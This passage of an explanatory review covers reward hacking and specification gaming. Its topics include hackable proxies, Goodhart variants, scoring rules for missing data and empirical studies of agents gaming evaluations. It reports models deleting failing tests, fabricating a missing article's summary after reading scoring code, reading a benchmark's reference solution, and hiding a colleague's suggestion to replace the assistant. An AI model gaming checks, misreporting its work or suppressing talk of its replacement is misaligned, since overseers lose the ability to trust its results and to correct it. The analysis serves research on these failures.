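Keeping a log does not seem to stop an agent from taking shortcuts. In a small BaitBench pilot, agents told to log their experiments cheated in none of three runs, compared with two of three without the instruction. But in the main study, where all agents had to keep a log, asking them to judge the validity of each experiment made almost no difference to how often they hacked (56.3 percent with the request and 55.6 percent without). The log is useful mainly to auditors, and only if the surrounding software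 writes it, because an agent that keeps its own log can leave runs out.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* recommends prevention where possible, by keeping the evaluation labels behind an interface that returns only a score. This stops an agent from training on the labels. The agent could still submit many models and keep the luckiest, so the operator also needs to limit submissions or check the selected model on fresh data.

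### Recording the analyses that were not reported

Even with a complete log of one agent's work, a reader cannot tell whether its conclusion is unusual among those that other competent researchers might have reached. To address this, Miao and colleagues ran many agents with opposing and neutral personas and recorded every model they fit. For the immigration question, 4,392 models passed review, and 71 percent of them gave a negative estimate. The researchers then calculated an "m-value", the probability that an analysis drawn from this collection would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Of the results that human teams had published on the question, 13.5 percent fell among the most extreme 5 percent.

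The whole collection cost about $100. Its contents depend on the agents, personas and prompts used to build it, although a second set of agents gave similar m-values. A low m-value is a reason to ask why a researcher chose that analysis, but it doesn't prove a mistake. The unusual analysis may be the only one that correctly handles some problem in the data, and thousands of agents can all miss the same problem.

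Gunsilius and colleagues measure the selection by a particular agent instead. They reset the agent and run it again on many random subsamples of the data. They then compare how often it chooses the same analysis on subsamples where the result looks favourable with how often it chooses it overall. The ratio, *λ*, is 1 if the results do not influence the choice. By Bayes' rule, when there is no real effect,

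P(p-value this low | agent chose this analysis) = *λ* × P(p-value this low)

With a *λ* of 2, the correction raises a reported p-value of 0.03 to 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5 percent. The agents' own attempts to correct for multiple tests failed because the set of tests they corrected for also depended on the data.

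The method needs many repeated runs and an agent that behaves consistently. It also holds the researcher's instructions fixed, so if the researcher sees a disappointing result, rewrites the prompt and starts again, replaying the agent with the final prompt will not reveal the earlier attempt.

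## When optimising a proxy departs from its purpose

Coding agents that delete failing tests and research agents that report only their luckiest runs raise their scores while making their results less useful. Theorists have worked out when a score can be raised this way and what tends to happen to anything the score doesn't measure.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies by their average reward, *J*. They call a proxy hackable if an agent could switch from some policy *π* to another policy *π*′ with the result that

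*J*_proxy(*π*′) > *J*_proxy(*π*) and *J*_true(*π*′) < *J*_true(*π*)

A proxy is unhackable if no switch from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. A proxy can be hackable even if no training run ever finds such a switch.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but as long as it either cleans a room or doesn't, no change that raises the proxy lowers the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1.

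Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that scores each clean room as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy gives a higher score for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning only the kitchen.

Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. For example, suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. Its expected proxy reward is 0.9 and its expected true reward is 1.9. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and always cleans the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 but the true reward falls to 1.

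Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward. The proof uses the fact that average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Small changes in the policy can shift these frequencies in any possible direction. If a non-constant proxy has weights different enough to rank some policies in a different order from the true reward, some small shift raises one reward and lowers the other.

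Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or that hardly ever act at random, does not help, because both restrictions still allow small changes to a policy in every direction. Considering only a finite list of policies does help. If at least two of them behave differently, some non-constant proxy is unhackable even though it does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. One can be found by gradually altering the true reward until it reverses the order of two policies. Along the way, the altered reward must tie them, and switching between tied policies cannot raise the proxy score. The theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, so the one the designers wrote may still be hackable.

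*Correlated Proxies* calls this standard too restrictive and argues for a threshold on true reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out the alternative, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if its own best policy does worse than that reference:

*J*_true(best policy for the proxy) < *J*_true(reference policy)

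A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom but skips the kitchen has a true reward of 2. This is an improvement if the reference is a robot that cleans each room half the time and earns 1.5, but it counts as hacking if the reference is one that cleans each room nine times in ten and earns 2.7. This definition fits ordinary usage better, but whether a behaviour counts as hacking depends on the reference chosen.

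Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. Under this definition, giving no credit for solving climate change counts against a dishwashing proxy, even though a robot is unlikely to stumble on a solution while learning to wash dishes.

### What happens to the things a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value. More of each is better, but limited resources force trade-offs, and each attribute has a minimum. A robot receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

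Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

A recommendation system illustrates the model. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero.

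| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Until the midpoint, the proxy and the total value rise together, so a designer who checked only then would conclude that the proxy worked.

The loss is modest here because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that total value can end up arbitrarily low. This happens if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the first condition holds.

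When a system chooses which cases to count, the mean over those cases doesn't reflect how many it counted. If dropping hard cases always improves the mean, then based on the model, we would expect an optimiser to count fewer cases. A classifier that can refuse cases without penalty does this by refusing the hard ones.

One remedy is a robot that leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, but its designers would have to protect a large set of things they may not be able to list. Another is for people to keep revising the proxy to cover whatever they currently value most for the resources it takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this brings steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If the robot may waste resources, people can guarantee against loss only by switching it off at once. Combining the two remedies leads to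 the best possible state in their model. Revision, whether alone or combined with the first remedy, requires people to keep control of the proxy, and an agent that steers its own feedback would undermine that control.

Including every attribute in the proxy may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent whose objective includes every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which catastrophic proxies still exist. In a simpler example in the paper, the state that scores highest on the proxy is the one people rate lowest.

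### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which optimising a measure stops helping or starts to do harm. Later writers usually list them as four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart arises because a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the highest scores are partly due to something else. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Picking the top scorer among five equally good methods is an extreme case, since its lead is entirely luck. This variant is the easiest to correct, because someone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount the high ones.

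In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. For example, a predictor's mean error is good evidence of its accuracy when measured over a hundred cases, but not when it is zero because there were no cases. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal share a cause, so that raising one does not raise the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case in which informative answers tend to be both long and good. A reward model may then learn to favour length, and optimising against it gives longer answers that are no better. Similarly, even if careful clerks leave few blanks in their records, a clerk can fill in the blanks without becoming more careful.

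In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy, as when a coding agent rewrites the test it is failing. Discounting high scores helps little, because the agent can keep changing what the score measures.

The harm also depends on how large the proxy's errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. If very large errors are not rare enough, the highest scores may come mostly from error instead of merit. A scoring rule that gives full marks for an empty set has a very large error.

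### Scoring missing data as the worst result

Suppose a system has to summarise 20 reports, and an evaluator scores each summary from 0 to 10. Fifteen summaries score 8 and five hard ones score 2. The system could improve the hard ones, or leave them out, as the predictor with 100 cases did with its 20 worst. It could also invent five worthless summaries that look good enough to score 6. The last column counts a missing or invented summary as 0.

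| What the system does | Mean over submitted summaries | Mean with missing summaries scored 0 | True mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Improves the five hard summaries from 2 to 4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Drops the five hard summaries | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Submits five invented summaries instead | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

When the evaluator averages only the cases a system submits, the system gets the best score by dropping the hard ones. This scoring rule is hackable because switching from "nothing new" to dropping hard cases raises the score while lowering the true quality.

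If a missing summary scores 0, the lowest possible score, leaving one out can never raise the mean. Unlike with a fixed penalty, the designers don't need to know how badly the system would have done on the missing cases. But this method requires a scale with a worst value. An error in metres has no upper limit, so the designers would have to cap it, and a system would then lose nothing by dropping cases it expected to reach the cap.

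For the first three policies in the table, the repaired score equals the true quality, so the score is unhackable. Adding the policy of inventing summaries makes it hackable again. Inventing summaries scored less than dropping them under the old rule, but under the new rule it scores higher than every other policy, including honest improvement.

If an invented summary also scores 0 when the evaluator catches it, a system loses nothing by inventing instead of leaving a gap. Suppose the evaluator catches a share *q* of inventions and gives each of those a score of −*k*, while the rest score 6. An honest gap is then the better choice only if

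*k* > 6(1 − *q*) / *q*

The penalty has to exceed 6 if the evaluator catches half of the inventions, and 18 if it catches a quarter. Designers could instead excuse gaps that the system reports, but they would have to check that the source was missing. Otherwise the system could drop hard cases by reporting them as missing.

The data-entry test in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* comes close to this situation, since its scoring code required an answer even for the task whose file was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article was missing, read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of the article. The test had no version that allowed gaps without penalty, so it shows that models fabricate under such a rule but not how much the rule increases fabrication.

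### Whether stronger optimisation brings more gaming

The same paper gives evidence that optimising a hackable proxy harder produces more hacking, for one kind of training. It compares four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the later model came from the earlier one through reinforcement learning on reasoning, using tasks such as mathematics and coding where software can check the answer. The later model gamed its specifications more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the outputs of reasoning models.

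Two of the eight settings tested for suppression directly. In one, a customer-service model had to give each customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured whether it withheld the link more often from angry customers than from satisfied ones. In the other, an email assistant decided which messages its user should read, and the researchers measured how much more often the assistant hid a colleague's suggestion to replace it than a similar suggestion about a different assistant. Averaged over the models, training raised the rate of gaming in all but one of the eight settings, so it rose in at least one of these two. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

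Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Letting models reason for longer at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning.

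Two other studies found no such rise. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at every step of a task and a second model choose among them. This raised the share of tasks that a smaller agent passed from 47.5 percent to 52.8 percent with four candidates and 55.2 percent with eight. An AI judge examined all 2,300 passing attempts and labelled 17 as reward hacking. The rate was 0.9 percent without selection and 0.7 percent with it. Nine of the 17 cases came from runs with four candidates, and four came from runs with eight.

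The second model never saw the test scores, though. It was told to choose the action most likely to make genuine progress, so the experiment provides little evidence about selecting for the score itself. Even so, in one case the second model repeatedly chose actions that helped the agent download the benchmark's own code and read the reference solution.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let a program rewrite the code of a research agent 99 times and keep each version that beat the best so far. They then tested three of the agents on a task that had not been used in the selection, speeding up small programs called kernels that run on graphics chips. The agents were shown only how fast a kernel ran in isolation. The researchers counted a kernel as hacking if it looked faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of the speedup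 inside a real training program. The hacking rate fell from 55 percent for the first agent to 39 percent for a middle one and 32 percent for the last.

The decline amounts to about nine of only 38 combinations of kernel and training program. Some kernels may also have failed to carry over because of unintentional errors. Srikanth and colleagues do not know which rewrites caused the decline.

The agents saw public scores, but the program kept or rejected each version according to hidden scores on held-out data. About a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score. If the program had selected on that score, it might have kept some of them. The last agent also had an instruction to prefer robust solutions because a hidden test would decide the result.

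The three studies therefore optimised for different things, and the direction of optimisation may matter as much as its strength. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which is harmless however strongly it is optimised. A system that moves far from its starting behaviour may reach large errors in the proxy, but it may also move where the proxy is accurate. A small change can reach large errors if an exploit is close by. Wahi cites a rewritten prompt that raised a model's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, while the model's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

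The method of optimisation also limits what a system can find. Choosing among candidates can only return what the model has already generated. If one candidate in 1,000 contains a given exploit, a batch of eight will include it about 0.8 percent of the time, whereas training can make the same rare behaviour common.

### Whether a trained model pursues its reward

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a model optimised for reward need not come to aim at reward itself. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever patterns of computation led to it. A model rewarded for passing tests might learn to write careful code, or pick up a habit of editing the tests, without having any goal that concerns its score.

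Turner's argument is a good reason not to predict a model's behaviour from the best possible policy for its reward, because training seldom finds that policy. But specification gaming does not require a model to want anything. GenProg's variants gamed their tests without having any aims, and Skalse and colleagues assume only that a search tends towards higher proxy reward.

Some models respond to information about how they will be scored. In one of the eight settings described above, the prompt includes a remark that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. Models chose that answer often enough that this setting had one of the three highest average rates of gaming. They may have been seeking points or may have read the remark as a hint about what the user wanted.

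### Unwanted goals from a correct reward

A second objection is that repairing the reward may not be enough, because a system can learn an unwanted goal even when every reward it receives is correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game in which they rewarded the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

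A system can also discard data that people need because it applies a rule that was correct only in training. Suppose a system learns to tidy records, and every blank record in its training data is a duplicate, so the reward correctly favours discarding blanks. Later a sensor fails and produces blank records that someone needs to see, and the system discards those as well. This would lower its score if anyone were still scoring it, so it is not suppressing the data to raise its score.

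The objection is sound. The designers of the record system need more varied training examples, including blanks that matter, and a better formula would not help them. But the line between a fault in the specification and a fault in the learning is not always clear. A reward that is right on every training example is still a proxy for good behaviour everywhere else, just as accuracy on one set of labelled images is a proxy for accuracy on all images. Where the fault lies therefore depends on whether the choice of training data counts as part of the specification.

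### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a general explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. What people want from a language model depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and an evaluator compresses these into a simple score, so different behaviours can receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may both get full marks, and a mean over submitted summaries cannot distinguish a system that had 15 reports from one that had 20 and hid five.

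Wang and colleagues add two forces. Optimisation pushes models towards behaviours that score well but take less effort than doing the task. Models and evaluators also adapt to each other, which can make their shared blind spots permanent. Under the hypothesis, as models become more capable, they should progress from exploiting surface features, such as the length of an answer, to faking their reasoning, manipulating the judge, and finally tampering with tests, logs or sensors.

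Wahi builds on this hypothesis but points out that compression alone does not prove that hacking must occur. A single number can preserve the whole ranking that a task requires, and such a proxy is safe under a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. The hypothesis can also fit opposite results. It can explain a rise in hacking with training as amplification, and a fall, as happened among the research agents, as the result of hidden scores reducing the compression.

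To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to fix those quantities in advance. They could take one starting model and a set of tasks with complete lists of requirements, then build evaluators that check all, half or a quarter of the requirements. They would train copies of the model against each evaluator for different lengths of time, and use an independent check to count how often a copy satisfied its evaluator but failed a requirement the evaluator didn't cover. The hypothesis predicts that this rate will rise with training, and rise faster where the evaluator checks less. For some of the copies, researchers could also repair the evaluators between rounds to see whether blind spots persist as predicted.

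The experiment should also include evaluators that omit the same number of requirements but differ in how easily a model can exploit the gaps. If the rate of hacking depended on the ease of exploitation and not the number of omissions, the amount of compression would be a poor predictor of hacking. The two rules for scoring summaries give a reason to expect this, because both reduce 20 reports to one number but only one rewards a system for leaving reports out.
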